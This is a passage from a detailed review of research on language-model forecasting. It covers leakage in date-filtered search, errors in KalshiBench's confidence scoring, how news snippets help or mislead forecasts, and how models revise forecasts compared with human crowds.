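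Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe a subtler leak. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. Each page may be correctly dated, but later events affected the ranking, so checking the pages one by one won't reveal the leak.

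### What the audits found

Builders of forecasting systems have tried to measure the leaks that remain after filtering. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, used a second model to flag suspicious results from a system that runs its own searches. They checked 502 search traces by hand and found leaks in 16 of the 81 that the second model had flagged and 9 of the 421 it had passed. Applying these rates to 4,411 search results, of which the second model had flagged 236, they estimated that about 1.65% leaked.

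That may be too low. The hand-checked sample seems to have over-represented flagged results (16% of the sample, but only 5% of all results), which makes the second model look better at catching leaks than it was. If it missed leaks among all unflagged results at the same rate as in the sample (9 in 421), the total is nearer 3%. Either way, leaks had little effect on the system's score. When Alur and colleagues replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flags, the score worsened by only 0.55%.

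However, their result depended on the model. When they put gpt-oss-120b into the same system, it scored better than any other model they tried, but they then found that 17% of its news queries had leaked, affecting 57% of the questions. A low leak rate with one model therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate with another.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, uses four defences to keep information from after the forecast date out of his forecasting system: a date filter on searches, a model that discards results with later content, date limits on data tools, and a block on web pages that might show the answer. A different model audited the 1,377 results that got through and found later information in 21 of them (1.5%). Because a forecaster reads many results per question, 14 of the 76 questions that used web search had at least one of these flagged results.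 The defences also discarded 30% of the clean results, so stricter filtering leaves the forecaster with less information.

A few leaked pages can also strongly influence a forecast. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) split models' explanations into single claims and measured how much each claim moved the forecast. Its questions resolved after every model's cutoff, so any real leak had to come from search. Leaked claims accounted for 17% to 18% of the total influence on the forecast with date-filtered search, and less than 1% without search.

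### What a sound test needs

The questions must resolve after the model's training cutoff, and the published cutoff is only approximate. Paleka and colleagues found that GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, could describe a mid-November meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping once they told it that its cutoff was November. The model may have guessed, since the meeting was already under discussion in October. They recommend leaving a margin of a few months or, more safely, using only questions that resolve after the model's release.

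This leaves too few questions, especially for the newest models. Liptay and colleagues at FutureSearch wrote their questions in October 2025 and resolved them by December. Claude Opus 4.7, with a cutoff of January 2026, showed leakage on them, so they couldn't test it. The first version of their benchmark, with 299 questions from early 2025, had gone out of date the same way.

The tester must also be able to confirm the answer on the day of the test, whatever it turns out to be. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Anyone given this question in a 2025 test can work out that the answer is no, because a yes could not be confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100.

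A model that can search needs either a live source or a frozen one, meaning a set of pages saved when the question was asked. FutureSearch saved about 10,100 pages per question at the time, because nobody can reliably collect them later. With a frozen source, the model can find only the saved pages, and the questions still go out of date as new models come out. El Lahib and colleagues note that FutureSearch's original system ranked its saved pages with a live Google search, so later events could still affect the order. For a sparse briefing, freezing the source takes almost no work, since the text is short and the model can't look anything else up. The main thing left to check is the cutoff.

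A live test uses questions that are still open, so there is no outcome to leak. Researchers have to wait for the questions to resolve, and they can't rerun a forecast under the same conditions because new information has come out since. Alur and colleagues collected open questions from a prediction market every night for a week in August 2025. By August 26, 64 of the markets had closed, too few to tell whether their system was better than the market price.

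## Forecasts from the question alone: KalshiBench

A model given only a question has to rely on its background knowledge, including any base rate it can work out. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models this way. The test, KalshiBench, takes its questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on elections, sports results, company announcements and much else.

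Nel chose 300 yes/no questions at random from those that closed after 1 October 2025. That date was the latest stated cutoff among the five models, which left no margin for error in the stated cutoffs. The questions span 46 days and include 83 on sports, 55 on politics and 47 on entertainment. Of the 300, 121 (40%) resolved yes. Nel gave the models each question and its resolution rules, with no news or market price, and told them to consider base rates, answer "yes" or "no", state their confidence from 0 to 100, and "be calibrated".

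| Model | Right answers | Brier score | Brier skill score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.227 | 0.057 | 0.120 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.347 | −0.446 | 0.298 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.346 | −0.437 | 0.297 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 0.433 | −0.799 | 0.395 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.339 | −0.407 | 0.284 |

Always answering "no" would have been right 60% of the time, and the models were right 5 to 10 percentage points more often. Their probabilities looked much worse. Always forecasting 40% would have earned a Brier score of 0.241, and only Claude Opus 4.5 did better, by a little. The paper presented this as one of its main findings, along with the claim that all five models were overconfident.

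The 40% baseline is a little unfair, because Nel counted it from the outcomes and no forecaster could have known it in advance. But the other four models also did worse than a Brier score of 0.25, which anyone can get by always forecasting 50%.

GPT-5.2's published score of 0.433 is odd, though, because it would have done better by claiming to be 100% sure of every answer. It would then have scored 1 on each wrong answer and 0 on each right one, for an average of 0.347.

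### Confidence in "yes" or in the answer

The prompt defined the number as the model's confidence that the answer is "yes". But it asked for the number right after the model's own answer, and it ended with the explanation that a model that is 70% confident should be correct about 70% of the time. A model that is 90% sure an event won't happen should write 10 if the number means confidence in "yes", and 90 if it means confidence in the model's own answer.

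GPT-5.2 evidently followed the second. It gave a number of 50 or more on 299 of the 300 questions but answered "yes" to only 69, so it combined "no" with 50 or more at least 230 times. If those numbers had been probabilities of "yes", it would have predicted "yes" almost every time and been right on 41% of the questions. Its actual answers were right on 65.3%.

Nel nevertheless scored every number as a probability of "yes". A "no" with 90% confidence counted as a 90% forecast that the event would happen. When the event didn't happen, the model scored 0.81 instead of 0.01, and when it did, the scores were reversed. Two-thirds of GPT-5.2's "no" answers were right, so it lost much more from the error than it gained.

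GPT-5.2 was over 90% confident on 104 questions, and 33.7% of those resolved yes. Because of the same mix-up, Nel reports this figure as the share GPT-5.2 got right and calls it worse than chance. Converting the column's percentages back into numbers of questions and adding them up gives 121, which is how many questions in the whole set resolved yes, whereas GPT-5.2 answered 196 correctly. In a separate table, Nel counted wrong answers directly and found that only 27.7% of GPT-5.2's answers above 90% confidence were wrong.

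### How far the mix-up reaches

A model that always wrote the probability of "yes" would have given 50 or more about as often as it answered "yes". The table compares the two counts and adds an estimate of the corrected Brier score.

| Model | Numbers of 50 or more | "Yes" answers | Published Brier score | Estimated Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 123 | 109 | 0.227 | 0.217 |
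| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 257 | 96 | 0.339 | 0.222 |
| Kimi-K2 | 222 | 81 | 0.347 | 0.235 |
| GPT-5.2 | 299 | 69 | 0.433 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-235B | 180 | 72 | 0.346 | 0.261 |

Claude's two counts nearly agree, so it mostly used the scale as the prompt defined it. DeepSeek answered "no" with a number of 50 or more at least 161 times, Kimi at least 141 times and Qwen at least 108 times. Qwen also gave numbers below 10 on 73 questions. These only make sense as probabilities of "yes", since a model that gave "no" a 5% chance would have answered "yes". Qwen seems to have switched between the two meanings from one question to the next, and Kimi seems to have done so less often.

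The estimates treat each number as the model's confidence in its own answer, so 5 and 95 both count as 95% sure. If c is the confidence and r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the squared error is (c − r)², which equals c² − 2cr + r. Nel's tables contain enough information to average each term. For GPT-5.2 the result is 0.662 − 2 × 0.534 + 0.653 = 0.247. Rounding in the tables could move the estimates by about 0.003, and calculating exact scores would require the raw answers.

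On these estimates, Claude and DeepSeek beat the base rate's 0.241, Kimi and GPT-5.2 are close to it, and Qwen is worse. So the claim that only Claude beat the base rate doesn't hold up, but the right ranking is unclear because differences of 0.01 or 0.02 on 300 questions could easily be luck.

The prompt in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) avoids the problem by asking separately for the probability that a question will resolve true and for the model's confidence. Even a clear scale can affect the answers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that models asked for confidence from 0 to 100 mostly choose from a few round numbers, and that a scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative answers.

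### The overconfidence that remains

Nel's table of average confidence avoids the mix-up because it uses the models' own answers and counts a 5 as 95% confidence. GPT-5.2 was 80% confident on average and right 65% of the time. The gap was about as large for Qwen (82% confident, 66% right) and somewhat smaller for Kimi (79% and 67%) and DeepSeek (74% and 64%). Claude was the least overconfident (74% and 69%). A model's calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, so GPT-5.2's calibration error is at least 15 points. That is still large, though well below the published 39.5.

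When the models were more than 90% confident, they should have been wrong less than 10% of the time, but DeepSeek was wrong 15% of the time, Claude 21%, GPT-5.2 28%, Kimi 31% and Qwen 32%. Similarly, about 30% of the events that Tetlock's experts were 90% sure of didn't happen. Qwen was also overconfident when it gave numbers below 10, whose meaning is clear, since 26 of those 73 events happened.

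Background knowledge helped the models choose answers but did little to help them judge which ones were right. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. GPT-5.2's average confidence was 77% on its wrong answers and about 82% on its right ones, and Claude's was 71% and 75%.

Nel also concluded that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, based mainly on GPT-5.2, which wrote by far the most and had the worst calibration error. The corrected figures support this only weakly. The three models that reasoned at length (GPT-5.2, Kimi and Qwen) have the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy, but they differ from the other two in many other ways, and Nel didn't run the same model with and without extended reasoning.

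### What background knowledge is worth

Claude's results can be broken down by category because Claude mostly used the numbers as the prompt intended. The baseline in the last column always forecasts the category's rate of yes outcomes.

| Category | Questions | Resolved yes | Claude's Brier score | Base-rate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 83 | 35% | 0.193 | 0.227 |
| Entertainment | 47 | 36% | 0.187 | 0.231 |
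| Elections | 24 | 21% | 0.172 | 0.165 |
| Mentions (whether someone will say a given word) | 19 | 37% | 0.357 | 0.233 |
| Politics and companies | 85 | 55% | about 0.265 | 0.247 |

The paper's category table leaves out politics and companies, so the last row comes from subtracting the other categories from the totals. Claude answered 75% of the election questions correctly, which Nel counts as a strength, but always answering "no" would have been right on 79%. Of the categories in the table, Claude beat the base rate only in sports and entertainment. A team's strength or a singer's popularity changes slowly, so knowledge several months old may still help, whereas questions about politics and companies probably depend more on recent news. The six questions on world affairs are too few to support any conclusion about geopolitics.

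Li, Li and Cong (2026) ran a larger test of the same kind in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, giving models only the text of Polymarket questions and asking for a probability. On up to 1,502 questions that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while the base rate scored 0.216. Some of the models may have seen outcomes in training, but the best score came from Opus 4.1, which probably had the earliest training cutoff of the four. The models also made very similar errors, which the paper attributes to hedging near the base rate, the opposite of the overconfidence in KalshiBench.

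The results by category don't match Nel's. Sports was one of the worst categories for all four Claude models. On 34 geopolitical questions, Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229. With so few questions, neither figure is strong evidence of how well models forecast geopolitics.

More recent models also beat the base rate without searching. Wang and colleagues asked for "your probability that the stated Yes condition will be met", which makes the scale clear. Claude Opus 5.5 had a Brier score of about 0.202 and GPT-6 Astra about 0.209. Always forecasting 62%, the share of questions that resolved Yes, would have scored 0.236. Six of the eight models did better than that, Kimi K3 roughly matched it, and the weakest model, Qwen3.6-35B, did worse. Two further models trained specifically to give calibrated probabilities also did worse.

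Most questions came with a few sentences of background, so this wasn't quite a test of the question alone. For example, the background for a question about the opening game of the American football season included the fact that Seattle had beaten the same opponent in the last Super Bowl.

When a model has no recent news, it can fall back on past outcomes. One question asked whether South Korea's central bank would hold its interest rate at 2.50% on 16 July 2026. Without search, the models extrapolated from a long run of earlier holds and gave another hold a 60% to 83% chance. The bank raised the rate. The models had no access to the news that its committee was already split, its governor had given guidance, and inflation was rising.

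Background knowledge helps much less when market prices indicate that the outcome is uncertain. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) collected 150 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026. They left out any priced below 10% or above 90%, and chose only questions that would close within two weeks. On the 144 that had been settled, market prices scored 0.215. Recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, scored between 0.258 and 0.300 without any evidence, which is worse than forecasting 50% every time. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' result, because their set includes questions that background knowledge helps a good deal in answering, while Tao and colleagues removed questions with lopsided prices.

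Some of the models' errors may come from remembering similar events wrongly. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, about 1,300 Polymarket questions that resolved in 2023 and 2024. They also had the models forecast newer questions from memory alone, and matched each one with the ten most similar old questions.

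Forecasts were worst when a model recalled the wrong outcomes for the similar questions. Its squared error was about 0.02 higher for each of the ten outcomes it got wrong than if it had recalled that outcome correctly but got some details wrong. The increase was about a third as large for each outcome it could not recall. Recalling both the outcome and the details correctly made no detectable difference compared with recalling only the outcome correctly. Bhaskara and colleagues point out that false memories may not be the cause, because thin coverage of a subject in the training data might lead to both poor recall and poor forecasts.

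Some overconfidence can be corrected without giving the model any new information. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), models forecast whether phase 3 cancer trials would be completed, and about 75% were. GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini scored between 0.101 and 0.130, where lower is better. Always forecasting the base rate scored 0.193, though the models may have done better partly because they remembered some outcomes. On average, their forecasts were slightly too low.

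DeepSeek answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials and scored 0.223, worse than the base rate. In repeated runs on 150 trials, its forecast switched between 0 and 100 for about a fifth of them. Platt scaling, which fits a curve to adjust a model's stated probabilities to better match how often events happen, improved DeepSeek's score to 0.148.

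## Adding ten news snippets: where the news helps and where it hurts

The models that predicted South Korea's central bank would hold its interest rate had no information about the split in its committee. One remedy is to put recent news in the prompt. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested this by asking four models the same questions twice, first without news and then with up to ten news snippets.

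They started with about 10,000 questions from the forecasting sites Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold, covering January to July 2025, after the models' training cutoffs. Many were useless as a test, such as one titled "Daily coinflip". They dropped the questions that few people had traded on, and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sort the rest by subject and remove the personal and trivial ones. They drew 150 questions from the remaining 392, with 25 each on politics, geopolitics, finance, technology, sports and entertainment.

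The four models were GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. In the first round, they got only the question and its creation date, without the background notes that the sites publish next to it. Karkar and Chopra prompted them to rephrase the question, list reasons for no and for yes, choose a probability, check whether it was too confident, and finish with YES or NO and a confidence from 0 to 1. In the second round, the snippets were added to the end of the same prompt. Karkar and Chopra found them by searching Exa with the question's own wording, asking only for pages from before the question's creation date, and they deleted later articles that got through. El Lahib and colleagues' tests of date filters suggest that some may have remained, which would make the news look more useful than it was.

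### Accuracy before and after

The table gives the share of right YES or NO answers without news and then with it.

| Model | Geopolitics | Technology | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84% → 80% | 68% → 52% | 44% → 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84% → 80% | 64% → 48% | 48% → 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88% → 76% | 72% → 64% | 40% → 68% |
| GPT-5 | 84% → 84% | 68% → 68% | 56% → 60% |

With news, all four models did better on finance, and none did better on geopolitics or technology. Three models got worse at entertainment (DeepSeek fell from 68% to 40%), three got better at sports, and accuracy on politics hardly changed. Over all 600 answers, the models were right 382 times without news and 373 times with it.

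With 25 questions per category, one question is worth 4 percentage points, so many of these changes could be chance. Claude and DeepSeek, for example, each lost four technology questions. Suppose each changed answer was as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. If exactly four answers changed, all four would go the same way one time in eight. If more than four changed, a net change of at least four would be even more likely. So no single change in the technology or geopolitics columns is distinguishable from chance.

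The largest changes were GPT-4.1's gain of seven questions in finance and DeepSeek's loss of seven in entertainment. If seven answers changed, luck alone would move them all in the same direction about once in 64 tries. But there are 24 comparisons (four models in six categories), so even these two changes are weak evidence. Several models moved in the same direction, but this adds less evidence than it seems to, because they all answered the same 25 questions with the same snippets. One misleading batch of snippets can lead three models to get the same question wrong.

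GPT-5, the newest of the four models, did not lose accuracy in any category and gained five questions overall. The other three each lost three to six. This may also be luck, but it would make sense if stronger models handled news better. All four are now old, and AI forecasters have improved a great deal since. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots finished only 0.26 points per question behind ten professional forecasters, a gap that chance could easily explain.

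Karkar and Chopra don't report how many questions in each category resolved yes, so it is unclear how impressive 84% on geopolitics is. If most of the geopolitical events didn't happen, as with the election questions in KalshiBench, a model without news could have done well by usually answering "no". News that made change sound likely could then easily have lowered its accuracy.

### Three errors

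Karkar and Chopra read the models' reasoning and describe three ways news misled the models, with one example of each. The probabilities below are the models' estimates of the chance of yes, as recorded in the paper.

| Question | Without news | With news | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 above 6,050 on 13 June 2025 | 34% | 54% | No |
| Tariffs on China above 150% by the end of June 2025 | 12% | 42% | No |
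| MATS applications open in March | 58% | 35% | Yes |

The first error is recency bias, giving too much weight to the latest headlines. The question about the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, dates from 11 June, two trading days before the deadline. Without news, the model didn't know the index's level. Its estimates ranged from 10% if the index stood at 5,800 to as much as 65% if it was already above 6,000, and it settled on 34%. With the snippets, it learned that the index was near 6,000 and read about record highs and rising forecasts from banks. It reasoned that a rise of 0.8% over two days is common, put the chance at 45% to 55%, and answered YES.

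An expert would have used the index level and ignored most of the rest, such as a bank's year-end target, which is very little help in forecasting this Friday's level. They would also know how far the index usually moves. If a typical daily move is about 1%, a typical two-day move is about 1.4%, and a rise of 0.8% or more over two days happens a little over a quarter of the time. The model looked for a base rate but got it wrong, probably because of the positive headlines.

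The outcome is poor evidence against the model, though. Lincoln Daily News' *How major US stock indexes fared Firday, 6/13/2025* (2025) reports that the index fell 68.29 points that day, to 5,976.97, after Israel attacked Iran. So it had closed the day before at about 6,045, five points short of the threshold. Karkar and Chopra call the second forecast overconfident, but 54% is close to even odds, and the forecast might well have been right without the attack.

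### Tariffs and rumours

The second error is giving too much weight to rumours. According to the main text of the paper, the model switched from NO to YES on the tariff question after reading headlines from late April and May saying that tariffs were likely to reach 150%. But in the appendix, the model still answers NO after reading the news, though its probability of YES rises from 12% to 42%. The appendix also dates the question to 11 April, so headlines from May should not have been among the snippets. The appendix is the safer source because it reproduces the model's full answer.

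Some of that rise was justified. Without news, the model's forecast left open which government the question meant and didn't account for the recent jump in US tariffs on China. The snippets gave figures of 54%, 125% and 145%, and a rate already at 145% needs only a small increase to pass 150%. The question's page on Manifold, where people bet play money, opened with the 145% figure, but the model's prompt left this background out.

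Traders on Manifold, who had the background knowledge, were more cautious. Soon after the question opened, they put *Tariffs on China above 150% by end of June* (2025) at 25%. Moving from 12% to 25% multiplies the odds by about 2.4, while the model's move from 12% to 42% multiplies them by about 5, so the model gave the news roughly twice the weight that the traders' price implies. The price later fell to 9%.

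An expert on trade would have known that the question required a tariff in force, not just a threatened one. China's commerce ministry had already dismissed further increases as a "numbers game", so Washington had little to gain from another one. The expert would also have known that tariffs add up. Electric vehicles from China already faced a separate 100% duty, which brought their total to 245%, and the traders argued at length over whether this settled the question. The question's author decided that it didn't, because the market was about new increases. A model that reads "150%" in a headline can't tell which of these rates counts unless it knows how the duties combine.

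### What does MATS mean?

Karkar and Chopra call the third error definition drift, in which the snippets change how the model interprets a word. One question was about MATS, a fellowship for people starting out in AI alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as their designers intend). Without news, the model correctly took MATS to be a recurring programme whose summer intake usually opens around March. But the snippets came from a search that used the question's own words, and many were about the Mid-America Trucking Show, held in late March. With the snippets, the model reasoned that exhibitors at a trade show apply months ahead, and it answered NO.

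The prompt made this error more damaging by having the model rephrase the question first, so the model wrote the trucking show into the question before it weighed any evidence. It noted that "applications" was an odd word for attending a trade show and that the initials could stand for another programme, but this only raised its estimate from 30% to 35%.

Someone who knew the field would have recognised the name and known its usual schedule. MATS had opened applications on 11 September 2024 for its previous programme, whose research phase started on 6 January. With the same lead time, applications for a June start would open in late February, so even an expert couldn't have been sure of March, but 58% was a sensible forecast. On 31 March, MATS (2025) advertised a summer programme starting on 16 June, with applications open until 18 April.

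The snippets on the S&P 500 and the tariffs mixed useful facts with hype, and the reader weighed them badly where an expert would have separated the two. The MATS snippets were about the wrong subject and contained nothing useful, so the best response was to ignore them and keep the earlier forecast.

Karkar and Chopra don't count how often each type of error occurred, so the examples don't show how much of the lost accuracy each type explains. DeepSeek-R1, which lost the most in entertainment, gave only its answer and its confidence, although the prompt asked for its reasoning.

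### Why the Brier scores need care

Karkar and Chopra also report Brier scores, but at least two of these can't be right. On geopolitics without news, GPT-4.1 answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, or 88%. Suppose a forecaster says YES whenever it thinks yes is more likely than not, and NO otherwise. On a right answer, its probability is on the correct side of 50%, so its squared error can't exceed 0.25. On a wrong answer the error can't exceed 1. The worst possible Brier score is therefore:

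0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34

The paper reports a score of 0.40 for GPT-4.1 without news and 0.46 with news. But at its 76% accuracy with news, the score could be no worse than 0.43.

The likely cause is the same mix-up over confidence scales as in KalshiBench. On the tariff question without news, for example, the model wrote NO with a confidence of 0.88. If that number is read as the chance of yes, a correct NO gets a squared error of 0.77 instead of 0.01. GPT-4.1's scores fit this explanation. It was right 88% of the time in geopolitics and 40% of the time in finance, yet its Brier score was worse in geopolitics (0.40) than in finance (0.33).

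Accuracy is the safer measure here because it doesn't depend on how anyone reads the confidence scale, but it is crude. On the S&P 500 question, a 20-point move changed a right answer into a wrong one, while a 30-point move on the tariff question left the answer unchanged because the model stayed below 50%.

### Tests in which news helped

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found clearer benefits from news in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. Adding news improved accuracy by 9% to 18% across models of different sizes and makers. They split a million articles into short passages and gave each model the five most relevant to the question, using only articles from at least a month before the question resolved. More than five passages brought little further gain.

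News is more likely to help with Chandak and colleagues' questions than with Karkar and Chopra's. Their questions ask for a name or a place, such as who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. A model can't fall back on answering "no" when it has no news, and an article that mentions the leading candidate gives it most of what it needs. Chandak and colleagues also wrote their questions from news articles, so the press had covered the subject of every question. A search on an obscure market question may return only irrelevant results, such as a trucking show.

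In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) used Kalshi questions and had one model search for news, so that every forecaster got the same articles. On a sample of 100 events, news improved the models' average Brier score. Market prices improved it more. Adding news to the prices improved the average only slightly, but it made the results more consistent.

News seemed to help more with politics than with sports or entertainment. Karkar and Chopra, however, found a gain in sports and hardly any change in politics. Entertainment benefited little in both tests, but neither test is a reliable guide to which subjects are best forecast with news.

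Yang and colleagues also describe two nearly identical questions about the price of Bitcoin on 4 and 9 July 2025. Adding news improved the forecasts for one date and worsened them for the other. They blame the worse forecasts on poor sources, including automated price predictions that ranged from about $83,000 to $122,000. This explanation is doubtful because the paper is inconsistent about which date had the worse result: in one passage the news hurt on 4 July and helped on 9 July, and in another it did the opposite. The example still shows how much the value of news can vary between similar questions.

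Yang and colleagues also asked models about events from before their training cutoffs, with and without search results. The search results often made answers worse for the events that models remembered least well. Answers worsened most on questions about an exact figure on an exact date, such as an approval rating, probably because the articles contained several similar numbers and dates. The tariff question posed the same difficulty because it involved rates of 54%, 125% and 145%.

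### More articles, higher forecasts

In all these tests the models had to decide how much weight to give the articles, and small models in particular seem to give them too much. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) measured this on 500 resolved questions from prediction sites, only 15% of which resolved yes. Most of the paper concerns fabricated articles, which it finds can shift a model's forecasts a long way, but it first compares forecasts with and without genuine news.

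Lu and Zhang used two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3-8B, which are far smaller than the leading models of 2026. For each question, a program searched only the news articles, out of 17.4 million, that a web crawler had saved in the 60 days before the forecast date. Using the crawler's date avoids leaks caused by false publication dates. The model rated the articles for relevance, summarised up to ten of the best, and made five forecasts, and the program took their median.

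The table includes AUC, another measure of refinement. It is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Forecaster | Average forecast | Brier score | AUC | Brier score without the average excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no articles | 33% | 0.159 | 0.707 | 0.127 |
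| Qwen, with articles | 49% | 0.250 | 0.722 | 0.134 |
| Hermes, no articles | 42% | 0.192 | 0.719 | 0.119 |
| Hermes, with articles | 48% | 0.226 | 0.750 | 0.117 |
| Always 15% | 15% | 0.127 | 0.500 | 0.127 |

The articles helped both models tell likely events from unlikely ones, but only slightly. They also raised the forecasts, which were already much too high, and this hurt the Brier score far more than the slight improvement helped it. Qwen with articles did no better than always forecasting 50%. Always forecasting the base rate beat both models, with or without articles, and the market prices did best, with a Brier score of 0.074.

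The last column is calculated from Lu and Zhang's figures. A Brier score includes the square of the gap between the average forecast and the actual rate of yes outcomes. For Qwen with articles, the gap is 49% minus 15%, or 0.34, and its square is about 0.116. Subtracting this from Qwen's score gives the score it would have had if all its forecasts had been 34 percentage points lower. Qwen's squared gap grew from 0.032 without articles to 0.116 with them, which accounts for about nine-tenths of the worsening in its score. Growth in Hermes's squared gap accounts for all of the worsening in its score.

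The model's average forecast was 20% with no articles and 46% with three to five. Some of that difference may be justified, because the press may write more about events that are likely to happen. But on the same 500 questions, Qwen's average rose from 33% to 49% with articles, so the articles themselves must raise forecasts. Even five articles written to give equal weight to both sides raised the average forecast by 3 to 7 points.

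One plausible reason is that newspapers report developments and seldom report that nothing has happened, so a reader who counts articles will find more and more support for yes. An expert would discount this, knowing that many reported developments never lead to the event in question. Lu and Zhang suggest that their models treated anything on the topic as strong evidence. For instance, Qwen was badly wrong on questions about a reported letter of apology from Volodymyr Zelensky to Donald Trump and about a media deal between ESPN and the NFL, where real coverage suggested the wrong answer.

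Lu and Zhang acknowledge that larger models may resist this better, but some of them also lean towards yes. Yang and colleagues asked five models for the probability of yes and, separately, for the probability of no, then put both answers on the same scale and averaged them. This improved calibration for four of the five, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, which suggests that they leaned slightly towards yes when asked only about yes.

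More news doesn't necessarily help, even when the articles are in date order. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) found no consistent gain from giving small models a whole run of news instead of the latest item. Lu and Zhang improved Qwen's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222 by having it make a separate forecast for each article, plus one with no article, and taking the median.

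Combining a warning with stricter article selection helped more. Lu and Zhang gave Qwen a prompt explaining that most such questions resolve no and that coverage of a possibility doesn't make it likely. They also let it keep no more than five articles, and only highly relevant ones. Its average forecast fell from 49% to 39%, its AUC rose to 0.744, and its Brier score improved to 0.184. They made both changes together, so it is unclear which helped more. Qwen's Brier score was still better, at 0.159, with the ordinary prompt and no news.

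## News that arrives in stages: how models revise a forecast

The experiments with snippets gave models all the news at once and asked for one forecast. In practice, news arrives a piece at a time, and a forecaster must decide how much to revise an existing forecast. On the water bill, an expert at 10% would barely change that estimate when the government repeats its vow, but would change it a lot when the final vote appears on the agenda. To check whether models do the same, researchers need a standard for how much a forecast should change. They have used the revisions of human forecasters and, less often, the actual outcomes of the events.

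### Revisions compared with a crowd's

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Assessing Large Language Models in Updating Their Forecasts with New Information*, used human forecasters as the standard for judging how models revise their forecasts. The previous section mentioned this paper under its earlier title, *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* Its test, EvolveCast, uses yes/no questions from Metaculus, where the community's forecast changes as people revise their own. All the questions date from after October 2023 and have at least 100 individual forecasts.

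The researchers treated each new comment on a question as a sign that something had happened. They searched for articles from the week before the comment, picked the one most similar to it, and kept only the title and headline. This produced 1,613 pairs, each with a question and a news item.

A model made two forecasts for each question, in separate prompts. The first prompt gave the date the question opened and no news. The second gave the date and headline of a news article. The model answered each prompt on a scale from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 10 (almost certain). Yuan and colleagues treated the difference between the two answers as the model's revision and compared it with the change in the community forecast.

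The six models were small, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). Three were reasoning models from DeepSeek's R1 series, and three were the ordinary models they came from. The models agreed with the crowd on whether the forecast should rise, fall or stay the same for 22% to 35% of the pairs, while choosing a direction at random would agree 33% of the time. The size of a model's revision typically differed from the crowd's by 15 or 16 percentage points, and all six models were, on average, further from the crowd after the news than before it.

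The models judged the effect of news better than these figures suggest. When Yuan and colleagues asked which way a headline should push the forecast, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model agreed with the crowd on 49% of pairs, up from 34% when they subtracted one forecast from another. Each forecast contains random variation, and the difference between two forecasts includes the variation from both.

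Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models' revisions are inconsistent and too small. The results support the first point well, but the second much less. Jhang (2026) points out in *Hearsay or Fact?* that Yuan and colleagues never directly compare the size of the models' revisions with the crowd's. Their main measure is the squared difference between the two revisions, which is the same whether the crowd moved 20 points and the model 5, or the other way round. The best evidence that the models are cautious is that the two larger reasoning models leaned heavily towards "still" when asked for a direction. The smallest model often answered "up" when the crowd had moved down or not at all.

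The scoring makes the sizes of the revisions even harder to compare. Yuan and colleagues rescaled the crowd's forecasts with a formula that leaves 50% unchanged but turns 100% into 73%, so a rise from 55% to 70% counts as a rise from 53% to 62%. The models could answer only in whole numbers from 1 to 10, so their smallest possible revision was about 10 percentage points, while a change of one percentage point in the crowd's forecast counted as a revision.

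### Why a run of news did no better

Yuan and colleagues also gave the three reasoning models every news item so far, in date order, instead of only the latest. Agreement with the crowd fell from 35% to 32% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 34% to 30% for the 8-billion one, and hardly changed for the smallest. With more items, the two larger models more often moved when the crowd had not. When asked for a direction, the 7-billion model wrongly answered "up" on such pairs 278 times, up from 221 when it saw only the latest item.

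Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models give old and new items equal weight, whereas human forecasters discount old ones. Repetition may be another reason. Suppose three articles over three months report the same vow to pass the water bill. A reader who treats each article as independent news that doubles the odds goes from 10% to 47%. The second and third articles add nothing, so the odds should double only once, to give 18%. The latest article usually summarises the earlier ones, so a model that reads only that one avoids much of this error.

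Adding the crowd's current forecast to the prompt didn't help either. The 8-billion-parameter model agreed with the crowd's direction on 31% of pairs with the forecast and 34% without it.

### Revisions compared with outcomes

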